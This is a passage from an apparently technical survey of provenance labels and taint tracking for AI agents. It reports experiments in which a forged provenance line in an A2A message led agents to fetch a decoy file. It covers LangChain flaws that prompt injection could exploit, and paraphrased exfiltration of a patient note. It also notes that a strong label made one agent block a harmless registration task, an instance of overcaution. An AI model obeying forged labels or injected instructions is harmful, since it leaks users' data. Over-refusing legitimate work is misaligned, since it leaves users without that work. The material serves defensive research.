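Without forgery, the attacker obtained the decoy file in 68% of runs against unlabelled Claude Code and in 2% of runs with the strong label. The comparison with unlabelled agents is less reliable than it looks, because Han tested them on a different day. In a smaller control experiment run within a single day, the weak label still appeared to help, but by less, and the difference was not statistically significant. The control did not include the strong label.

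On Claude Code, a single forged line removed most of the strong label's benefit, leaving it no better than the weak one. On Hermes the forged line raised the rate from 34% to 52%, and on OpenClaw it made no significant difference under the strong label. Han can't say which component explains these differences, because the three agents differ in their prompts, permission checks and memory all at once. Results also varied by model. With the strong label and no forgery, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max refused every time, while Kimi K2.7 Code failed to refuse in about 62% of runs, rising to 95% with the forged line.

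The effect of a text label also depends on the rest of the prompt. In another 320 runs with one of the models, Han gave the agents a memory of an earlier task of the same type. A remembered success raised the share of runs without a refusal from 40% to 81%, and a remembered failure lowered it to 6%. For Claude Code with the strong label and no forgery, a remembered success raised the share from 10% to 80%.

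The strong label also sometimes blocked legitimate work. Han asked agents to register a harmless calculator service, a task that resembles the first step of the attack. OpenClaw always completed the task, but Claude Code running GLM-5.3 completed it in all 20 runs without the label and in none with it.

These figures probably overstate how well text labels work, because the attacker used one family of attack and did not adapt it to the defence. However, Han gave the A2A connection no privilege levels, which may have made the attacks more successful than they would be in a real deployment.

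Han concludes that a claim about provenance is part of the content and can't prove where the content came from, but cautions that the results don't apply to signed messages. In these experiments, information outside the text could have exposed the forgery. A2A carries the sender's identity in an authentication header, separate from the message, and the receiving software can detect that a message came over A2A regardless of its first line. A policy check based on that fact would give the same result with or without the forged line.

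### A marker that user data could imitate

In-band markers can also fail when ordinary code reads them. LangChain, a framework for building agents, converts its objects into plain data for storage or transmission and rebuilds them later. In the converted data, a reserved dictionary key marks a LangChain object. The converting functions did not escape user dictionaries that contained the same key, which would have meant altering them so that the rebuilding code could tell them from real LangChain objects. The rebuilding code therefore turned this user data into genuine LangChain objects. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

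The fuller advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), identifies the model's own responses as the most common route for an attack. A response has fields for free-form metadata, and a prompt injection can influence what goes into them. Some of LangChain's streaming functions converted the response and rebuilt it, which an attacker could use to obtain secrets, such as passwords, from the program's environment variables. The attacker could also create objects, though an existing check limited these to LangChain's approved classes. Some of those objects make network calls or open files when they are created.

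An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself, because knowing who wrote a file doesn't help if the writer failed to distinguish markers from user data.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 by escaping the key. The maintainers also limited the damage a similar mistake could do. By default, the loading functions now rebuild only classes on an allowlist, do not read environment variables, and block a template format that can run code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a matching flaw in LangChain's JavaScript library.

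The standard way to protect an in-band marker is to escape any imitations of it in the data. This works when the code that writes the data and the code that reads it follow the same exact rule. A language model follows no such rule, so even if a program escapes every fake label in a stranger's message, the model might still act on the altered text.

The rule can be hard to get right even between two pieces of code. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported a way around the new escaping, along with older functions that still rebuilt more kinds of object than they needed. One possible consequence was a poisoned chat history, in which an attacker's data came back as a message from the user, the model or the system. Such a message is a forged provenance record, since the agent relies on a message object's type to identify its supposed author. Versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 fix the bypass,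 and LangChain is retiring the older functions. According to the advisory, applications are unlikely to be exposed if they reduce user input to a plain string before passing it to LangChain, because a dictionary with the reserved key then never reaches the framework.

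## How taint-tracking systems have lost or laundered labels

Perl and Ruby offered taint tracking, in which the interpreter, the program that runs the code, marks data from untrusted sources and carries the mark to everything derived from it. The mark is a label with only two values, tainted and clean. The interpreter kept the marks itself, so input could not imitate them as it could LangChain's marker, which sat in data that users could write. Programs still lost these labels, usually without any attack on the label itself. Some operations returned a new value without the mark, and others changed a value so that its mark was no longer correct.

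### Perl's approved way to launder data

In Perl's taint mode, every simple value, such as a string, has a taint flag. The flag belongs to the value, not the variable that holds it, so it follows the value from one variable to another, according to SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. If a program passes a tainted value to certain operations, such as running a shell command, Perl stops the program with a fatal error.

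Programs have to use some outside data, so Perl lets them clear the flag, which Perl's security manual, perlsec, calls "laundering". The program compares the data with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted text, and extracts the part that matches, which Perl then treats as clean. The manual's example accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots, which normally have no special meaning to the shell.

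In Perl, a programmer clears the taint flag on data by extracting it with a pattern match. Researchers in information-flow control would call this endorsement, because the programmer has the authority to trust the data. But Perl does not check whether the pattern is strict, so a pattern that accepts every character marks any input as clean. A programmer who uses a pattern only to split a line into fields also clears the flag on each field, perhaps without meaning to. The `source_integrity` field in Microsoft's Agent Framework has the same weakness.

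Perl's manual recommends taint checking mainly to people who trust their own code but not the data it receives. FIDES likewise assumes that its tools' code can be trusted but the data they receive cannot.

### Ruby operations that dropped the mark

Ruby took the idea of taint tracking from Perl. Objects from outside the program could carry a taint mark, and a setting named `$SAFE` determined how strictly Ruby treated them. At `$SAFE` level 1 and above, Ruby was supposed to raise an error when a program used tainted data in a dangerous operation.

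In October 2018, Ruby's developers announced CVE-2018-16396, a flaw that let two conversion methods lose taint marks. `Array#pack` turns a list of values into a string according to a format, and `String#unpack` does the reverse. The result should be tainted if the input is, but it wasn't with the format codes B, b, H and h, which handle bits and hexadecimal digits (usa, 2018). A program that converted untrusted input with one of these codes and then checked for the mark could wrongly treat the data as clean. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-16396* (2018) lists the fixed versions as 2.3.8, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 and 2.6.0-preview3.

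Ruby's regression test for the flaw checks each format code separately, 12 for packing and 10 for unpacking. The rule can be stated in one line, but a fault in handling any one of these codes breaks it, and packing is only one of many operations that build new strings.

In an earlier flaw, Ruby kept the taint mark but did not check it on some calls to native functions, which are compiled code outside the interpreter. *Object taint bypassing in DL and Fiddle in Ruby (CVE-2013-2065)* (usa, 14 May 2013) reported that calls made through the DL and Fiddle libraries ignored the mark, so a tainted string could reach a system command at any `$SAFE` level. The missing check violated Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor must always be invoked. Ruby 1.9.3 patch level 426 and Ruby 2.0.0 patch level 195 fixed the flaw.

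The advisory describes a gap in the fix. Ruby couldn't taint numbers, and native functions often accept a memory address, which is a number. If a program passes the address of a tainted string instead of the string, the library has no mark to check. The advisory therefore recommends that programmers check the string themselves before converting it to an address. Any system that can label only some types of data has this problem wherever code converts a type it can label into one it can't.

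### Why Ruby removed taint tracking

Ruby's developers argued for years about whether the mechanism was worth maintaining. In 2013, Maeda reported in *Remove $SAFE* that Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, had agreed to drop level 4, the strictest setting, and asked whether to remove the rest as well. Charles Nutter, a developer of JRuby, which runs Ruby programs on the Java virtual machine, supported removing the rest. He pointed out that nearly all C code attached to Ruby, including third-party extensions, had to maintain the marks and the checks, and that a single omission opened a security hole, so every new function added to the risk. In his experiments, removing the taint checks also made some small operations 10 to 15% faster.

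Nutter wanted security to depend on the execution context instead of on objects. Under his proposal, a thread would either be allowed to evaluate new code or not, whatever marks its data carried. Nathan Zook disagreed, arguing that level 1 had a narrow, understandable purpose, which was to stop programs from executing tainted data, and that it would have prevented a recent series of attacks on Ruby web servers. He also expected developers who faced a long list of permissions to switch them off. Zook's argument is good for level 1, where the programmer is honest and only the input is hostile, but it doesn't apply to level 4, which people used to run other people's code.

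One such user, B Kelly, had run third-party plug-ins at level 4 since about 2006. Kelly wanted to stop a well-meaning but buggy plug-in from destroying a user's files, but would not have relied on the sandbox to protect anything valuable from a malicious one. Agent developers who install third-party tools in the same process as the agent are in a similar position.

On 29 August 2019, Naruse (2019) proposed removing taint tracking from Ruby altogether in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*. His main reason was that the libraries that brought data into Ruby programs usually didn't mark it as tainted. He showed that Rack, the standard interface between Ruby web servers and applications, left the query string of a web request untainted, even though any visitor can write it. He also cited several vulnerabilities in the taint mechanism and the effort of maintaining it. By 17 October, a developer meeting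 had agreed to the removal (Endoh, 2019).

The Rack example is the most useful part of this history for agent designers. Ruby treated unmarked data as clean, so one library that didn't use the mechanism made it ineffective for every application built on that library. The Agent Framework's original default for unlabelled tools carried the same risk.

When Ruby 2.7 disabled taint labels, it kept the methods for setting and clearing them but made those methods do nothing. They produced a warning only if the user had turned on verbose warnings. This let old programs keep running, but it created a hazard because programs that relied on the labels would run without them. Daniel DeLorme had said he would rather remove the method that reads the label than have it always return "not tainted", because a missing method is an obvious bug and easy to fix.

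### Rails marks that outlived a change

Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, marks safe text instead of unsafe text. When an application inserts a string into a web page, Rails normally escapes it, converting characters with a special meaning so that the browser displays them as text. Without escaping, an attacker could submit a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, which is known as cross-site scripting. Rails does not escape `SafeBuffer` strings marked `html_safe`.

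This is a better default than Ruby's, because a string that loses its mark is only escaped one time too many. The danger is that a string can keep its mark after its content changes, so Rails removes the mark when a program changes a marked string in place. This requires Rails to recognise every method that can make such a change.

Ruby 3.2 added a method, `bytesplice`, that replaces part of a string. According to Ruby on Rails' *Possible XSS Security Vulnerability in SafeBuffer#bytesplice*, Rails did not yet recognise that the method changes a string, so a program could insert untrusted text into a safe string and the string would still count as safe. Upgrading Ruby could therefore make the label wrong even though Rails' own code had not changed. Users of older Ruby versions were probably unaffected. GitLab's advisory database lists the flaw, CVE-2023-28120, under 15 March 2023, and Rails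 fixed it in versions 7.0.4.3 and 6.1.7.3.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-33170, became public in March 2026. When a program changes a safe string in place, Rails correctly records that the string is no longer safe. But if the program then used that string as a template and filled in values with Ruby's `%` operator, the record was not carried over to the resulting string, according to Ruby on Rails. The new string counted as safe even if the values came from an attacker. Rails fixed this in versions 8.1.2.1, 8.0.4.1 and 7.2.3.1. MITRE's public list of software flaws includes an assessment of the flaw, dated 25 March 2026, that records no exploitation.

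The same fault could occur in an agent. Suppose a program creates a draft reply to Marco, labels it as readable by him, and later appends Priya's sales figures to the same object. The label is genuine and unaltered, but it describes the draft as it was before the figures were added. Immutable strings would prevent this fault and both Rails flaws in the form reported.

### Code the tracker can't follow

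Native code causes trouble beyond Ruby's Fiddle library, because a tracker built into an interpreter can follow only the code that the interpreter runs. TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues presented in 2010, had to work around this limit on Android phones. It modified the virtual machine that interpreted apps' code in order to mark private data, such as the phone's location, and report when an app sent that data over the network.

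Native libraries ran outside the virtual machine in which TaintDroid tracked marks. For calls to these libraries, TaintDroid relied largely on an approximation, giving the returned value the combined marks of the arguments. It let apps load only the native libraries that came with the phone's firmware, so it did not support apps that included their own native code. Enck and colleagues in effect made the firmware's libraries part of the trusted computing base.

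An agent loop can't observe what happens inside a remote server or a shell command either, so FIDES also derives the label on a tool's output from the tool's inputs. Those inputs include stored data, because a tool can save a secret during one call and return it during a later call whose arguments are harmless. The rule works only if the developer knows what the tool can read.

### Copying a secret without assigning it

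Even when a tracker can follow every instruction, it may miss an implicit flow, in which data influences a result through a decision instead of being copied into it. In this example, `secret` is a single bit, 0 or 1:

```
copy = 0
if secret == 1:
    copy = 1
send(copy)
```

The program assigns only the constants 0 and 1 to `copy`, and both are public. A tracker that follows assignments therefore labels `copy` public and lets the program send it, even though `copy` always ends up equal to `secret`.

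The program still leaks the secret if the tracker gives the secret label only to variables assigned in the branch that runs. When the secret is 1, the assignment runs, `copy` becomes secret, and the tracker blocks the message. When the secret is 0, the program skips the branch, so `copy` keeps its public label and the program sends a 0. The recipient can therefore infer the secret from whether a message arrives. To prevent this, the tracker has to label every variable that either branch could have changed, which requires analyzing the program text as well as the run and marks much more data as secret.

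Perl deliberately doesn't track some implicit flows. One tainted value normally taints the whole expression, but Perl's manual describes an exception for an expression that uses a tainted value only to choose between two fixed strings. The result is untainted, because it doesn't make sense to distrust text that the programmer wrote. This is reasonable for a label about trust, although an attacker can still choose between the two strings. For a label about secrecy, the same exception would permit the leak in the example.

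TaintDroid also ignored implicit flows, to keep the phone fast. This matters more when the code is hostile, because a hostile programmer can copy data one bit at a time through branches, which an honest programmer has no reason to do. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, concluded that taint tracking works well for detecting attacks on benign software but is of limited use against software designed to evade it. They showed that simple techniques could defeat it.

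This conclusion supports using taint tracking inside an agent's process for the agent's own code and for trusted tools, but it gives little reason to rely on it for a hostile plugin, or for a program that a model wrote after reading an attacker's instructions.

### When a model paraphrases

Language models make the problem harder because a conventional tracker can't follow copying or branching inside a model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researches a topic on the web and writes a memo. A hidden instruction on one page tells the agent to include a confidential patient note, rewritten in an analyst's style. The memo gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment but repeats no phrase from the note, so a text search for the note's wording would miss the leak.

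FIDES labels a model's output according to everything the model was shown, not just what it used, so a paraphrase keeps its source's label within a single run. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024 to estimate which inputs influenced the response and pass on only their labels. This restricts less data, but if the estimate misses an influential input, that input's label is lost.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that estimates influence from the log of a finished run, which includes tool calls, their results and the model's reasoning. It looks for flows from sources, such as a web search, to sinks, such as sending an email. It also saves its taint marks alongside stored data, so it can connect a source in one session to a sink in another.

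For each sink, it first looks for content from the source in four ways:

1. It adds a unique random code to the source text when the tool returns it, and checks whether that code appears in the call to the sink.
2. It measures how much wording the two texts share, as the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter text. It reports a flow if the ratio is at least 0.15.
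3. It converts both texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from a document store or from memory.
4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one with the sink, because one malicious paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text in the log with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports a flow. The question is sensible, but the answer is one model's prediction of another agent's behaviour, and the confidence score comes from the same model.

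One of the paper's own examples also shows that the two kinds of influence are hard to separate. A poisoned search result persuades an agent to send its findings to an outside address. The address in the agent's call comes directly from the search result, yet Cai and colleagues present this as a case that leaves no trace in the data.

### What NeuroTaint found and missed

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they wrote with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear, but no flow connects them. The researchers ran the agents on GPT-4.1 mini, repeating each scenario five times and taking the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from a source to a sink as strong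 evidence of a flow. Precision is the share of reported flows that were real, recall is the share of real flows that were reported, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows reported (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of implicit influence, while the baseline found 17. It did worst on text that had been reworded or passed through several steps, finding 75 of 85 cases. Those 10 misses, out of 13 in total, happened mostly because repeated paraphrasing had pushed the similarity below the threshold.

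Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios in which the agent's output had the same topic as an untrusted source but did not derive from it. TaintBench contains only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got every one wrong. An agent that researches one subject all day would produce many situations like this.

The comparison with NeuroTaint is weaker evidence against FIDES than it first appears. The FIDES baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On the other 16, its recall was 0.675. Many of its false alarms are also expected from a conservative rule. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that measure only whether an agent did something unsafe.

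Results also depend on the agent's model. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model blocking some attacks before they reached the sink, because the benchmark still counts those attacks as missed flows. Opus also reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had reported in the main test, dismissing all 16 false alarms and keeping 179 of the 187 real flows.

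NeuroTaint works best as an audit tool. It adds about a quarter of a second per run, but it checks a run after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent a leak. If a developer used its verdicts to clear labels, the 13 flows it missed, 6.5% of the real flows in the benchmark, would be laundered.

NeuroTaint also depends on a log that no one has tampered with. The paper assumes an attacker who can publish web pages and send emails but has no access to the environment in which the agent runs. NeuroTaint collects its data through a Python component that developers attach to the agent, and nothing in the design protects that component from other code in the same process. It would therefore not protect against a hostile plugin that could alter the log.

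### A ceiling on relabelling

NeuroTaint tries to recover labels that a system has lost. *APPA* deals with data that was never labelled, and limits how far a later decision can loosen the restrictions on that data. When a tool returns unlabelled data, APPA records the source as unknown instead of assuming a default label. The agent's state then consists of the established label L and a list of unresolved sources. The agent can keep working with the data until it requests an action whose policy check needs the missing label.

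At that point, APPA runs a cast, a function that the developer has registered to assign a label λ to an unknown source. Each cast c has a ceiling, the least restrictive label it may assign. In APPA's notation, a ≤ b means that a is at least as restrictive as b, and ∧ does the work of the join. APPA accepts the cast's answer only if

λ ≤ ceiling(c)

and then replaces L with L ∧ λ. Since L ∧ λ ≤ L, a cast can never loosen a label that the agent has already established. If no cast applies, or if the answer exceeds the ceiling, the check fails and APPA blocks the action.

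Suppose Alex's agent has so far read only material that Alex, Priya and Marco may all see. A plugin then returns Priya's sales email without a label. The developer has registered a cast that works out an email's readers, with the ceiling {Alex, Priya, Marco}. If the cast correctly returns {Alex, Priya}, the agent can no longer write to Marco. If it returns a set that includes an outside address, APPA rejects the set. But if a bug makes it return all three names, APPA accepts them because they are within the ceiling, and the agent may send Marco the sales figures.

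The proof depends on ruling out that last case. *APPA* sets out to show that leaving tools unlabelled at first is safe, in the sense that any action it allows would also have been allowed if every tool had been correctly labelled from the start. Let λᵤ be the correct label for the unknown source. The proof assumes that every cast is sound, meaning λ ≤ λᵤ. It follows that

L ∧ λ ≤ L ∧ λᵤ

so the label that APPA checks is at least as restrictive as the correct one. Without this assumption, the ceilings still limit how much a bad cast can release, but a check can pass when it should fail. The guarantee thus rests on the casts being correct, and APPA includes them in its trusted computing base. This is an improvement on Perl, where a careless pattern can make any input clean, because a developer can set a low ceiling for a cast that nobody has examined closely.

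In tests with three models, agents protected by APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. These results are for the whole system, which includes several other mechanisms. None of the 20 office scenarios in the researchers' own benchmark was designed to test a cast that returns an overly permissive label.

One of those other mechanisms resembles Perl's pattern matching. APPA can have a separate branch of the agent read untrusted data and return only values of a fixed form, such as a yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from a list. This keeps an attacker's sentences out of the main agent, but the branch can still return a false answer in the correct form. *APPA* therefore leaves the developer to decide whether to trust the value. The fixed form doesn't make a value safe to release either, since a yes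 or no about a secret document reveals one bit of it, as the four-line program did.

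## Immutable label objects in Python, Java and JavaScript

An immutable value object holds a piece of data and its label, and neither can change after the object is created. To use different text, a program has to build a new object, and the code that builds it recomputes the label from the inputs. This prevents the fault in Rails' `SafeBuffer`, where a string could stay marked as safe after its text had changed.

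Alex's reply to Marco can serve as an example. In Python, `frozen=True` makes an object's fields read-only, a `frozenset` is a set without methods for adding or removing members, and `&` takes the intersection of two sets:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Labelled:
    text: str
    readers: frozenset

def combine(a, b):
    return Labelled(a.text + b.text, a.readers & b.readers)

draft = Labelled("Hi Marco, ", frozenset({"Alex", "Marco"}))
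sales = Labelled("sales are up 4%", frozenset({"Alex", "Priya"}))
reply = combine(draft, sales)    # readers: Alex only
```

The new object `reply` has the reader set {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco. The old `draft` still exists with its original text and readers, and the agent may send that.

If a function appends the sales figures to `draft.text` instead of calling `combine`, Python raises an error at the assignment. In an ordinary class, the assignment would succeed and the draft would keep its old readers even though it now contained the sales figures.

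Shared references can cause the same fault less visibly. Variables in all three languages refer to objects, so several parts of a program can hold the same object without their programmers knowing. The check might approve a message and queue it, and a formatting function that still holds the message might then add a paragraph before the mail tool sends it. If the message is immutable, the mail tool sends exactly what the check approved.

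A frozen object protects less if it contains something mutable. If the example had used an ordinary `set` for the readers, a function could not have replaced the set but could still have added Marco to it, because adding a member doesn't assign anything to a field. Every other object that refers to the same set would then also have Marco as a reader. Programmers call this shallow immutability. A label is deeply immutable only if everything it refers to is immutable. The label in the example is deeply immutable because its fields hold only strings and a frozenset of strings.

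### What Python enforces

Some immutability is only a convention. Programmers start a field's name with an underscore to show that others should leave it alone. A type checker can also report assignments to a read-only field before the program runs. *Statically enforcing frozen data classes in Python* takes this approach, which avoids the small overhead of a run-time check. Code that ignores the underscore or the type checker's report can still change the field.

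Frozen dataclasses like the one above take effect at run time, but according to the official Python documentation, "It is not possible to create truly immutable Python objects", and `frozen=True` only emulates immutability. It adds two methods to the class that raise an error when code assigns to a field or deletes one. Ordinary assignment in the constructor would trigger the same error, so the constructor sets the fields through a lower-level method that other code can also use. A frozen dataclass therefore catches accidental changes but does little to stop code that deliberately changes a label.

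Dataclasses also partly guard against shared containers. Python rejects a class definition that gives a field a list as its default value, because every object created without its own value for that field would share the list. Python checks whether the default is hashable, meaning it can be a dictionary key, which is a rough sign that it can't change. It does not check values that code passes in later.

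Labels with several fields are often stored in dictionaries, as they are in the Agent Framework's `additional_properties`. Python had no built-in immutable dictionary until version 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, which added `frozendict` (Python documentation, *What's new in Python 3.15*). Stinner and Na (2025), in *PEP 814*, the proposal for the new type, chose not to make it a subclass of `dict`, because `dict`'s own methods could then have modified it. This design protects against modification better than the frozen dataclass does. *PEP 814* also notes that `MappingProxyType`, an older read-only wrapper, gives easy access to the underlying dictionary.

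The Python Steering Council accepted *PEP 814* in February 2026 but asked for more modest claims about sharing data between threads, because a `frozendict` is "only shallowly immutable". If a label stores its readers in a list, code can still change the list. A developer can catch this case by hashing each new label, since a `frozendict` is hashable only if all its keys and values are. This check misses most objects of user-defined classes, which are hashable even though they can change.

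Merging two labels with the `|` operator can also produce a wrong label. The operator builds a new `frozendict` from two others and, where both have the same key, keeps the value on the right. If the left label has integrity "untrusted" and the right one "trusted", the result is "trusted". Immutability doesn't prevent this error, because the new label is already wrong when it is created. The program should have computed a join instead of merging two dictionaries.

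A separate proposal, *PEP 795*, would add deep immutability to Python. Its `freeze` function makes an object and everything it refers to immutable, even when the references form a loop. *PEP 795 revamped*, a later rewrite, gives programmers control over how far freezing spreads and adds escape hatches. It also ties the design more closely to sharing objects between sub-interpreters, which are separate Python interpreters in one process. According to EuroPython's *Immutability* (2026), the designers had a prototype running on Python 3.15 by July 2026, but the proposal had not yet been accepted. If Python adopts it, anyone who relies on it for labels will need to know which objects use an escape hatch.

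*PEP 814* and *PEP 795* both describe their benefit as preventing unintended modifications. *PEP 841* (Na and Sobolev, 2026), a draft for Python 3.16, notes that a program can redefine the name `frozendict`, so a tool that reads the source code can't be certain what a call to it returns. It proposes a notation, `f{...}`, that no program can redefine. The notation is meant to make programs faster and easier to analyze, but label code has the same weakness, since other code in the process can redefine the function that joins two labels.

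### A taint library and an abandoned sandbox

Conti and Russo (2010), in *A Taint Mode for Python via a Library*, built a label system in ordinary Python without changing the interpreter. Their library, about 300 lines long, defines special versions of strings, integers and some other built-in types. Each value carries a set of tags naming the attacks it might enable, such as injecting a command into the operating system. When a program combines values, the result gets the union of their tags. The developer marks which functions return untrusted data, which are dangerous to call with it, and which clean it and so remove a tag.

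Python strings are immutable, so code can't change the tagged text in this library. It can modify the tags, though, because they are stored in an ordinary set.

Labels could also get lost when an operation returned a plain value. Conti and Russo had to add a method to keep the tags when a tagged string was joined to the end of a plain one. They could not tag Booleans because Python doesn't allow subclasses of that type. If a program passes a tagged string to an outside library that doesn't handle tags, the result may also come back without them. Developers can wrap the functions they call so that the tags carry over, but they have to know which functions need wrapping.

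Conti and Russo assume that the code they analyse is not malicious, and they leave out implicit flows on the same ground.

Victor Stinner, who later co-wrote *PEP 814*, spent three years trying to make it safe to run potentially malicious code in Python. His pysandbox ran untrusted code in the same interpreter as trusted code and was designed to hide sensitive objects from the untrusted code. Stinner first proposed an immutable dictionary in 2012 as a step towards building the sandbox into Python, but the proposal was rejected.

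In November 2013, Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, announced that he was giving up. People had found new ways out of the sandbox ever since its release in 2010, and in a recent security challenge they had found two in less than a day. Stinner fixed both but concluded that the design itself was at fault, for these reasons:

- Python has so many features for inspecting a running program that blocking the obvious routes to a protected object is not enough. Unrelated functions can lead to it indirectly.
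- A single bug anywhere in Python's core could defeat the sandbox, so a reviewer would have to examine all of it. Two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C.
- The protections made the sandbox impractical for anything beyond simple arithmetic. Code inside it could not even delete a dictionary entry in the normal way.

The second reason is Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to analyse completely. Stinner recommended putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox instead. Code that could escape pysandbox could also reach a frozen label in the same interpreter, however carefully the label's author had frozen it.

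### Final fields in Java

In Java, a program assigns a `final` field once, when it creates the object, and the compiler rejects any later assignment. This protection is shallow too. A final field that refers to a set of readers always refers to that set, but other code may be able to change the set's members. A label class should therefore store an unmodifiable copy.

In Java, a program can also use deep reflection to look up a field by name at run time and change it, even if the field is private and `final`. Pressler and Buckley (2025) explain in *JEP 500*, a proposal to close this gap, that Java's developers allowed such changes in version 5 of the Java Development Kit so that serialization libraries could fill in fields when rebuilding saved objects. In retrospect, they consider it a poor choice. Little code changes final fields, but because any code can, nobody can rely on a final field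 keeping its value.

By default, code in JDK 26 can still change a final field through deep reflection, but Java prints a warning. A later release will raise an error instead. *JEP 500* (Buckley, 2026) compares the plan with Java's module system, which went through the same three phases between Java 9 and Java 17. In February 2026, the second and third phases had no release number yet.

The warning is unreliable for an agent with many plugins. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) explains that Java prints it only once per module and treats all code on the class path, the traditional way of loading libraries, as one module. If a harmless library on the class path changes a final field at startup, Java prints nothing when a plugin on the same class path later changes a label. Developers who don't want to wait for the new default can start Java with `--illegal-final-field-mutation=deny`,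 which turns each attempt into an error, or with the `debug` setting, which prints a warning every time.

The person who starts the application can grant exceptions, but a library can't grant one to itself. This suits an agent that loads third-party plugins, although an exception for one old library on the class path also covers everything else there.

Deep reflection has never been able to change the fields of a Java record, a compact kind of class for fixed data added in JDK 16. Writing a label as a record therefore gives it protection that other classes do not yet have.

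These rules don't cover some ways to change a final field. Native code can still try to change one, with undefined results that may include memory corruption. Java's developers are removing an old internal interface that allows such changes, but JDK 26 has no specific warning for code that uses it to change a final field. Serialization libraries can still use a special interface to fill in the fields of classes marked `Serializable`. This bypasses the constructor and its checks, so an ordinary label class is safer without that marking.

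### Frozen objects in JavaScript

JavaScript's `Object.freeze` stops code from adding, removing or changing an object's properties, and a frozen object cannot be unfrozen. An attempt to change it raises an error in strict mode, which modern modules always use, and otherwise fails silently. The freeze is shallow, and it doesn't protect the contents of the built-in `Set` and `Map` types. If a label keeps its readers in a `Set`, code can still add readers even after both the label and the set are frozen.

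A class can instead keep the set in a private field, whose name starts with `#`. Only code inside the class can read or change the field, and JavaScript has no counterpart to Java's deep reflection. The class can offer a method that checks whether someone is among the readers but none that adds readers. Freezing doesn't affect private fields either, so the class's own methods could still change the set.

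Neither feature protects the built-in functions that a policy check calls. All the code in an ordinary JavaScript program shares these functions, and any of it can replace them. If a plugin replaces the function that searches a list, the check may get a wrong answer about a label that hasn't changed.

Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language that developers can load as a library, addresses this with three functions:

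- `lockdown` freezes the built-in objects. It has to run before any untrusted code does.
- `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable from it through properties and prototypes, the objects from which it inherits its methods.
- `Compartment` runs code with its own set of global names, so a plugin has network access only if the application provides it.

This comes closer to isolating a plugin than anything in standard Python. However, `harden` does not freeze the contents of a `Map` or a private field, and a plugin in a compartment can still run forever or use up the process's memory.

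### Changing a label and minting a new one

Suppose every label in Alex's agent is deeply immutable and no code can bypass its immutability. A plugin that formats emails receives Priya's sales email, labeled with the readers {Alex, Priya}. The plugin has to read the text to do its job, so it can also create a new object with the same text and the readers {Alex, Priya, Marco}. If it returns that object, the check will let the agent send the figures to Marco, even though the original label hasn't changed.

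Immutability does not restrict minting, which means creating a new label. Programs that use immutable objects have to create a new one whenever they need a changed value. Protecting labels therefore also requires deciding which code may mint a label that is less restrictive than the labels of its inputs.

| Mechanism | Changing an existing object | Minting a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Python frozen dataclass | Error on ordinary assignment | Any code in the process |
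| Python `frozendict` | No methods for it, but its contents may be mutable | Any code in the process |
| Java class with final fields | Possible by deep reflection, with a warning in JDK 26 | Any code with access to the constructor |
| Java record | Not possible by deep reflection | Any code with access to the record |
| Hardened JavaScript object | Not possible for its properties | Any code that has the function that creates it |

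In Java, protecting labels from changes can conflict with controlling who creates them. A record's constructor must be at least as accessible as the record itself, so plugins that can use a public record can also create one. An ordinary class can have a private constructor, but by default deep reflection can still change its final fields.

A private field in JavaScript provides some evidence of an object's origin, because the class can test for the field and reject an imitation that merely has the same methods. But the test doesn't show which code called the constructor or whether that code supplied the right label.

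Even when labels are immutable, the variable that holds an agent's current context label has to be mutable, because the label becomes more restrictive as the agent reads and the loop must replace it after each tool result. Code that can assign to this variable can substitute a different label. Code could likewise replace the whole entry in `additional_properties`.

Immutability is still useful because it reduces what a developer has to protect. A reviewer can concentrate on the code that creates labels and the variables that hold the current ones, instead of checking every line that touches a labelled object in case it changes the label.

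### Trusted Types: minting only through a registered policy

Trusted Types, a web browser mechanism, restricts the creation of typed values as well as changes to them. It protects against cross-site scripting in code that runs in the browser, where a page passes an attacker's text to a function that treats it as HTML or script. The W3C draft standard *Trusted Types* (2022) describes locking down these functions so that they accept only "non-spoofable, typed values" instead of strings.

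MDN's *Trusted Types API*, a guide for web developers, explains how a page sets this up:

1. The developer writes a policy, which has a name and a function that makes text safe, for example by removing scripts from HTML.
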